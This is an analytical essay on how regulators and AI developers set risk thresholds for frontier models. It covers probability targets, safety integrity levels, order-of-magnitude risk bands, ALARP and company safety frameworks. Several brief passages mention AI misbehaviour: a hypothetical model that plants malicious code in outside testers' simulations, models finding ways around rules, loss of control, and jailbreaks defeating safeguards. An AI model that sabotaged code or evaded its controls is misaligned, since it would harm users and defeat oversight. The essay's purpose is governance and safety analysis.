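People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because they differ in how they value human life, future generations and the environment, and in how cautious they want to be when they know little. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, so society might as well start discussing them. That is a good reason to discuss them, but it doesn't show that the result should be a number. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds tend to rely on adding up harms and benefits, while the acceptability of a risk can also be judged by whether the people affected consented or whether the company used the best available technology.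 A threshold can still allow for fairness. For example, American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

### Informing a decision without determining it

Because the risk estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues conclude that thresholds should inform decisions about AI models but not determine them. A company whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Alternatively, the company might have to run further tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

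They allow similar discretion when a company uses a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. If the estimates suggest that the capability threshold is too lax, the company may still keep it because the model's abilities are very beneficial, or because it has good reason to distrust the estimates. But they also say there is nearly always good reason to distrust the estimates, so a company that decides for itself could use this exception every time. A veto held by someone outside the company would be a much stronger safeguard.

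The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received matching advice on its draft guidance about misuse. The draft recommended that developers decide whether to release a model by comparing their risk estimates with a risk threshold. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and three colleagues objected that the estimates were too unreliable for this. They wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one input to a broader judgement. All five worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but wrote in their own names. Two of them had co-written the paper with Koessler, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support.

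Schuett and colleagues also proposed that developers of the most capable models should release them only after a safety case had passed an internal review, with outside input where appropriate. Under their suggested wording, the safety case should demonstrate that the risk of misuse stays within the company's tolerance. Developers would therefore have to argue for the same comparison that Schuett and colleagues had objected to. They say that in early safety cases, developers could simply argue that any model below certain capability thresholds is safe enough, and that their model is below them. But somebody still has to estimate the risk to justify the claim that models below those thresholds are safe enough.

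Their proposal has a practical advantage over a number alone, because the developer would have to explain what would invalidate the safety case. For instance, a developer might state that its case no longer holds once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak.

### Stricter evidence for worse harms

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, would keep the principle behind aviation's target and leave out the number. He describes one in a billion as a "design-assurance target", a standard for the design and the argument supporting it rather than a failure rate that anyone has measured. For alignment he treats it only as an analogy, because three things are missing:

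- **Base rates:** there are no long records of how often alignment fails.
- **Defined failure modes:** researchers cannot list the ways in which it might fail.
- **Stable conditions:** the models and their surroundings keep changing, so past behaviour is a poor guide.

This objection applies less strongly to a target for a misuse filter. If a model gives a useful answer to a request for nerve-agent instructions, that is a fairly clear failure, and testers can count such answers. Conditions still change as attackers learn, but whoever sets the target can specify the attacker and the date of the test. An alignment target for catastrophic failures has none of these advantages.

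Navaie also argues that no set of tests can establish a failure probability for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. As with test images, the number of inputs matters less than how they are sampled, because nobody can randomly sample situations that have not arisen yet.

He proposes requiring stricter evidence for a safety claim as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse, instead of setting a number. His code of eight principles for researchers is meant to make claims easier to check, and he doesn't present it as a way to certify that a system is safe. He compares it to clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about drugs more reliable.

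Current research falls well short of this. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small and he assessed the papers alone, but the 95% interval for the share of papers that do has an upper limit of only 28%.

A developer can't tell from his principle when to stop collecting evidence. Two people could agree that a safeguard against biological weapons needs far more testing than a spam filter and still disagree about whether 20 expert attacks are enough or 3,000. A numerical target would at least give them a common standard for that argument.

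### Do the required practices produce the required reliability?

Safety engineers have long argued about a similar gap in safety integrity levels (SILs). In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill (2000) explains that a risk assessment produces a single level, which then determines a list of development practices. The people who write the standards choose those practices by judgement. According to Redmill, a company can follow them carefully without achieving the level's target failure rate, and a company that did achieve it with complex software could not prove that it had. He still values the level as a target because it makes developers take more care where a failure would be more dangerous.

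The SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs*, written for safety engineers, finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended software techniques to a failure rate, and says that any link could hold only on average. It says that claiming the rate on the basis of compliance with the techniques alone is an abuse of the standard.

One way to prevent such overclaiming is to cap the credit that any safeguard can receive. Redmill describes a British defence standard from 1996 that set such caps, called "claim limits". However good a SIL 4 function seemed, its designer could not claim that it made failure any rarer than "remote". If a catastrophic risk had to become "improbable", which was one grade rarer, the designer needed a second function. An AI regulator could refuse to credit any one filter with a failure probability below one in a hundred. A developer with a target of one in 10,000 would then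 need at least two safeguards and good evidence that they fail independently.

Railways offer some evidence that the practices work. Short (2019) recalls in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that when railway engineers adopted SIL 4, its failure rate was a matter of expert opinion. Decades later, he gathered figures for onboard train-control units and four kinds of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes. He estimated that the units and interlockings had run for about 710 million hours without causing an accident. Counting one accident to be cautious, he calculated a rate of 1.4 per billion hours. The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.2 per billion hours, and both figures fall within the SIL 4 range.

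But SIL 4 limits dangerous failures, and most of those do not cause an accident. If one in ten did, 1.4 accidents per billion hours would mean 14 dangerous failures, which meets only SIL 3. Short knew first-hand of two or three unsafe failures and found almost no published data on them. He also had to estimate how many units were in service, although he left out many systems he had no figures for.

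His study shows that experience can eventually support a target that began as an opinion. A million copies of an AI model would run for 710 million hours in about a month, but their record would be less informative than the railway equipment's. A person who gets help with a weapon from a chatbot is unlikely to report it, whereas a train crash is hard to miss. The railway equipment also stayed in service for decades, far longer than AI companies keep a model in use.

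### Three policies for a model that is ready now

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with a record like that of GPT-6 Astra. The model resists almost all hidden instructions in the company's own tests, but plants malicious code in 29% of an outside tester's simulations. Twenty experts have tried and failed to get its help with a biological weapon. The regulator's target for the misuse safeguards is one failure per thousand attackers, and it has adopted Russell's limit for loss of control. The regulator could follow any of three policies, which would lead to different decisions.

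| Policy | Decision on the misuse safeguards | Decision on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse permission until the developer shows that it meets the target | No release until about 3,000 expert campaigns have failed | No release |
| Treat the target as a design goal | Release possible, with the missing evidence on record | Release possible, but the number gives designers little guidance |
| Set deterministic requirements for the worst events | Release if the safeguards withstand a list of specified attacks | No release if the regulator requires proof; restricted release if it accepts physical barriers |

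A regulator could **refuse permission** until a company proves that it meets the target, as Russell's demand for proof implies. The great merit of this policy is that the company bears the burden of proof, as a drug maker does. Complying would be expensive but possible for the misuse safeguards. For loss of control, a more lenient target would hardly help, because even a limit of one in a million a year, a hundred times more lenient than Russell's, would take 3 million system-years to demonstrate. The regulator would in effect be imposing a moratorium on models of the present kind, and should defend the policy as one. The regulator would also need a way to exempt harmless models. Koessler and colleagues suggest using the computing power used in training as a first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny.

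A developer using the target as a design goal would work backwards from it to decide how many safeguards to build and how much to test them, then publish the evidence and the shortfall. The regulator might allow a release to vetted customers while testing continued. This approach suits misuse safeguards better than alignment measures, because nobody knows which change to a model would reduce its chance of escaping control from one in a million to one in 100 million.

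A target would soon stop affecting decisions if missing it had no consequences. Koessler and colleagues explain that many industries avoid this by setting two limits on risk. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit may not proceed. Between the two limits, companies have a duty, British in origin, to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say this duty is vague and can discourage innovation.

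An AI regulator could set the upper limit at a level that tests can demonstrate and the lower limit at the level it would like to reach. If the upper limit were one safeguard failure in ten attackers, a developer would need 29 attack campaigns, all unsuccessful, to show compliance with 95% confidence. The company in the example has 20, so it would have to wait for nine more, provided that it had fixed the number of campaigns in advance. One in a thousand would remain the goal.

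**Setting deterministic requirements.** A deterministic test checks whether a system would survive a particular disaster, regardless of how likely that disaster is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found such tests alongside probability estimates in all five industries it reviewed. A nuclear operator has to show that emergency cooling would prevent core damage if a coolant pipe broke at the same time as the worst single failure of a safety system. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical moment of take-off. Probability estimates cover what these tests leave out, such as the chain of equipment failures and human errors behind the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979.

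The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a submarine only on facts that people can verify by observation, measurement or testing. It doesn't accept probability estimates, because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine both approaches. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should provide deterministic proofs for those harms. Their precedents support a weaker requirement, that a system survive specified events. The pipe test shows that a reactor can survive a broken pipe, but it doesn't show that a meltdown is impossible, and nuclear regulators also limit the probability of core damage.

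They accept that developers cannot prove today's models safe. Nobody can list all the credible accidents for a general-purpose model, models can find ways around rules, and nobody can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore call for urgent research into AI that developers can prove safe. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal mathematical methods will work for such complex models, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are for much simpler software. Until developers can provide such proof, requiring it would have the same result as refusing permission.

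A regulator could apply deterministic requirements to a model's surroundings now. It could require developers to run dangerous tests on computers without an internet connection, which would have prevented the agents in AISI's July tests from acting against real people. For misuse, it could assume that an attacker has already defeated the refusal training, and require the remaining safeguards to stop every attack on a fixed list. Inspectors could check both requirements without estimating a probability. The list would still omit attacks that nobody had thought of, and many customers could not use an agent without internet access.

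## What do qualitative bands accept in place of a number?

A developer that can't show a failure rate of one in a thousand can still make a looser claim. It can give a range, such as one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or call the risk "low". It can also leave likelihood out, name an ability that would make a model dangerous, and promise certain safeguards for any model that has it. The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both allow claims like these without requiring a probability. A range can serve most of the same purposes as a number if its endpoints are published, but a word like "low" is of little use without a published definition.

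### Ranges a power of ten wide

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has the most fully specified set of ranges. It adapts the method that nuclear engineers use for accidents they have never seen. As in SaferAI's method, assessors break each scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. They then place the result in an *order-of-magnitude band*, a range one or more powers of ten wide, and grade the severity of the harm separately. They use a table to combine the two grades into a risk level from 0 to 9.

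| Likelihood | Marginal (1+ deaths) | Tragic (20+) | Severe (700+) | Devastating (40,000+) | Extreme (3.5 million+) | Globally catastrophic (500 million+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
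| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An event can reach a severity grade through deaths, financial damage, lost jobs, environmental harm or social disorder, each of which has its own entries. A plane crash is an example of "tragic", and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 are an example of "severe".

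The severity boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The first boundary is 21, the next is 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on, with each result rounded. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a sequence that grows this fast because harm from AI can cascade through society. The bands therefore widen as the harm gets worse. "Marginal" covers a 20-fold range of deaths, while "extreme" covers a range of more than 140-fold. Likelihood can also vary tenfold within an "extreme" cell, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of about 1,400 in expected deaths.

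The likelihood scale has a gap between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, and the band below the gap is for things like perpetual motion machines. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year lies at the upper edge of this gap, so a risk ten times lower than his limit would not fit in any band.

Assessors also have to choose a period, such as one year or five. A one-in-2,000 chance over five years is about one in 10,000 a year, so readers need to know the period to interpret a band. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to whoever uses the results to decide which risk levels are acceptable.

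The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, tried to connect bands to decisions. It convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss "risk tiers", which are categories of expected harm with responses agreed in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the memo on the meeting, suggests four tiers as an illustration: "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". It sets no cutoffs, but gives an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Both middle tiers would then have to fit between 1% and 5%.

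The memo recommends numerical tiers wherever somebody can model the risk. Cyberattacks are its best candidate, because small attacks will probably come before large ones and organisations already report them. Where estimates would be too uncertain, it recommends defining tiers by scenarios, with a full disaster at the top and partial versions of it lower down. Tiers based on an AI model's abilities are its last resort. Campos, Schuett and Wisakanto all helped to write the memo, so it doesn't independently confirm their other papers.

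Wide tiers can weaken the incentive to make small improvements. Caputo and colleagues imagine a refusal technique that costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model. If each such technique removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a developer would need 22 of them, costing $11 million, to cut its risk tenfold, the width of one band. A developer starting at the top of a band would still be in that band after the first 21, though one closer to the lower edge would need fewer to leave it.

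### Risks in the wrong order

Combining two bands into one score can also rank risks in the wrong order. The table gives a score of 9 to a 20% chance that four million people die, which is 800,000 expected deaths. It gives only 8 to a one-in-200 chance that all eight billion people die, which is 40 million expected deaths, or 50 times as many. This ranking is even harder to justify for anyone who thinks extinction is bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

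The score is also coarser than the likelihood bands it is based on. In the "globally catastrophic" column, every level above zero covers two bands, a hundredfold range. An extinction risk exactly at Russell's limit and one 90 times higher both score 6. A developer could cut its risk by almost 99%, or let it grow almost a hundredfold, without changing its score.

A third distortion is that the summary of an assessment doesn't combine the risks of separate scenarios. It shows the highest level that any scenario reached, which stops assessors from diluting a serious risk by averaging it with trivial ones. Suppose they find 100 independent scenarios, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. Each scores 5, so the summary shows 5. But the chance that at least one happens is about one in 20, which would score 7.

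Wisakanto and colleagues reduce all three problems by also publishing a count of scenarios in each cell and the reasoning behind each estimate. Readers who have these can ignore the score, but the problems remain for a regulator or board that sees only the summary. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical scores can conceal uncertainty and look more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

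### What does "low" mean?

A *qualitative band* is a verbal grade of risk with no probability attached. In 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" and that of the later Claude Opus 5.5 "low". The words alone show that the risk rose, but not by how much. One reader might assume a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, and another a rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Both would assume a tenfold increase, but the second reader's estimates would be a thousand times higher than the first's.

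People can agree on a phrase for a probability and still mean very different odds by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the report, then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, that their answers ran from 20% to 80%, a factor of four, although they had all approved the phrase. Words for small risks leave more room for disagreement, because one in a thousand and one in a billion could both pass for "very low".

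Aviation avoids the problem by assigning numbers to its terms, so "extremely improbable" means one in a billion per flight hour. An AI company could do the same with wide ranges, for example by defining "low" as a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year. Outsiders could then object that the evidence didn't support the rating, or that one in 100 was too high to count as low. Without a definition, they would first have to guess what probability the company meant by "low".

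Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, suggests a way to judge grades like these by treating the first version of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as an instrument for measuring something nobody can observe directly. Such an instrument should be valid, meaning that a higher grade corresponds to a higher risk, and reliable, meaning that different assessors reach the same grade. Nobody can test validity for catastrophes that have never happened. Reliability is much easier to test, since a company could give the same evidence to two separate teams and see whether both wrote "low".

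### Abilities in place of likelihoods

Most AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use these thresholds in two ways. Meta may stop development or withhold a model if it crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI instead tend to apply stricter safeguards at each higher level of capability.

A threshold of this kind is easier to check than a probability, because testers can at least try to test whether a model has the ability. But it shows only that harm is possible. If ten times as many people tried to build biological weapons, a given model would become more dangerous without crossing its threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are hard to justify unless someone ties them to a particular way of causing harm. Otherwise, a company can say that it has installed the filter its policy requires, but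 not why that filter is strong enough.

Many companies also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some starting point. Depending on the company, the starting point may be what people can do unaided, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. European transport regulators use a similar rule, that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. This kind of rule works as long as the standard of comparison doesn't get worse. Otherwise, small increases can accumulate. If each new model is allowed to be 20% riskier than the last, the risk can pass ten times its original level after 13 releases.

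Much then depends on what a company does if it reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. In the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, according to Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether the company pauses therefore depends partly on how close its competitors are, which doesn't affect how dangerous its own model is.

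### What the commitments and rules accept

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for more than the Seoul commitments, which require no estimate of risk. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer must set criteria for how much risk it will accept, compare its estimates with them, and explain why it went ahead with a release. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, hold the model back, or withdraw it. The criteria must include a safety margin to cover three kinds of error:

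- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have missed some of what it can already do
- users may get round the safeguards or switch them off

The code is much less strict about how developers express the risk, and lets them use numbers, words or a mixture. Its examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high" for probability and impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A safety margin is hard to apply to the first two. A developer with a limit of one in 10,000 can aim for one in 100,000, but there is no obvious way to leave a tenfold margin below "moderate".

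Experts haven't pressed strongly for numbers either. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges drew the largest share of neutral answers, 32.2%. The most strongly supported statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. These views are in tension, because an outsider can hardly verify that a risk is below "moderate" without knowing where "moderate" begins. Private-sector respondents were also close to neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the others leaned in favour.

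### ALARP: a duty for the middle band

British nuclear regulation sets two numerical limits on risk and applies a qualitative test between them. A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Engineers call this duty ALARP, for *as low as reasonably practicable*.

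The middle (ALARP) band spans a factor of 100, which makes it as coarse as anything in the risk table for AI. But a plant operator in this band has to keep looking for precautions and explain why it rejected the ones it didn't take, whereas a company that rates its AI risk "low" may do nothing further.

For example, suppose an AI developer could check the identity of everyone who wants help with advanced biology. The check would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Suppose also that the regulator values a life at $10 million and considers a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeds ten times the benefit.

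| Chance of the attack per year, before the check | Deaths avoided per year, on average | Value | Cost as a multiple of the value | Must the developer add the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.25 | $2.5 million | 8 | Yes |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.01 | $100,000 | 200 | No |

Both risks lie between the British limits, and a company could call either "low", but the duty requires the check for only one of them. A developer therefore can't apply the duty to an expensive precaution without estimating where in the band its risk lies, though it doesn't need a probability to justify a precaution that costs almost nothing.

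ALARP also needs its upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Without that limit, a developer whose model had a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe could argue that it had already taken every affordable precaution. For catastrophic risks, somebody still has to set the limit, either as a number or as a list of events that the system must survive.

### Nine attackers or eleven

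People argue most about cases near the edge of a band. Suppose a regulator uses the table above and lets a developer release any model that scores 4 or less. The developer is worried about a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people, which counts as "devastating". It expects nine capable attackers a year and gives each a one-in-99,000 chance of success with the model's help. The chance of such an attack is then one in 11,000 a year, which scores 4, so the developer may release the model.

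An outside reviewer accepts everything in the developer's estimate except the number of attackers, which she puts at eleven instead of nine. Her estimate is one in 9,000, which scores 5, so the developer may not release the model. Nobody knows the number of attackers well enough to choose between the two figures. A second developer's estimate of one in 900,000 scores 4, the same as the first developer's own estimate, although the risk is about 80 times lower.

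When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasoning and then use the highest estimate that still seems well justified, which here would be the reviewer's. Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer that puts borderline cases in the worse tier. They would make the buffer larger where measurement is poor and where the harm is more severe.

A developer can calculate the size of the buffer. Suppose it is 90% sure that the true risk is within a factor of three of its estimate, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The true risk then has a 44% chance of being above one in 10,000, which would put it in the higher band. To be 95% sure that it isn't, the developer would need an estimate of one in 30,000 or lower. If the developer were 90% sure only to within a factor of ten, it would need an estimate of one in 100,000 or lower, and the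 buffer would take up the whole band.

A single numerical limit has an equally sharp cutoff, and replacing it with bands adds more cutoffs. The best protection is to publish the estimate and its uncertainty alongside the band. A board can tell that a decision is close if it sees "one in 11,000, give or take a factor of three", but not if it sees only "4" or "low".

### Do frameworks without probabilities claim too much?

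Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their criticism for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI. The views are their own. They examined safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. None included a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe or gave a figure for the risk remaining after all safeguards.

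OpenAI's 2023 framework came closest to a numerical target by stating in words what risk it would accept. The company could release a model whose remaining risk was rated "medium" and keep developing one rated "high". Collman and colleagues think this was far too lenient, because "high" included a model that could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

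Their main complaint is that leaving out probabilities makes the companies sound more certain than they should. To show this, they add the words they think the frameworks omit. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", but it could only mean models it had assessed as posing those risks, since tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

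Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can help build a biological weapon, and the company's tests would miss that ability one time in ten. If the model passes, there is about a one-in-41 chance that it has the ability. Under a framework that records the model only as "below the threshold", the company treats that chance as zero and releases the model without the stricter safeguards.

Collman and colleagues make the same point about dangers that a company leaves out. Anthropic said it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic could have justified the omission by arguing that the risk was below some percentage, but not by saying it didn't understand the risk. They want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has identified, even if the figure is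 a guess. They suspect that companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would scare off investors and alarm politicians, though they admit they are guessing at the motives.

Some of this is out of date because the companies have revised their frameworks. xAI adopted numerical limits for a time, although those were failure rates on tests, not probabilities of catastrophe.

Defenders of bands can reply that a band claims no more than the evidence supports. Wisakanto and colleagues defend their tenfold ranges this way, arguing that an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. The disagreement between the two papers is smaller than it seems, because Rogero helped write both. A developer that published its risk in tenfold bands, with reasons, would answer much of the MIRI series' criticism.

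But a band still needs evidence for its upper limit. A developer that puts its risk between one in 100 million and one in 10 million a year is claiming that the risk is no higher than one in 10 million. Showing that by testing would take 30 million system-years without a failure, however far the band extends below that limit. The reply is weaker still for an undefined word such as "low", since nobody can tell whether the word goes beyond the evidence without knowing what it rules out.

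In the earlier example, a developer's safeguards withstood 20 expert attacks. That result is compatible with any failure rate from zero to 14%, so it excludes only part of the top band on the tenfold scale. If the developer reported a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100, it should disclose that the claim rests almost entirely on its own judgement.
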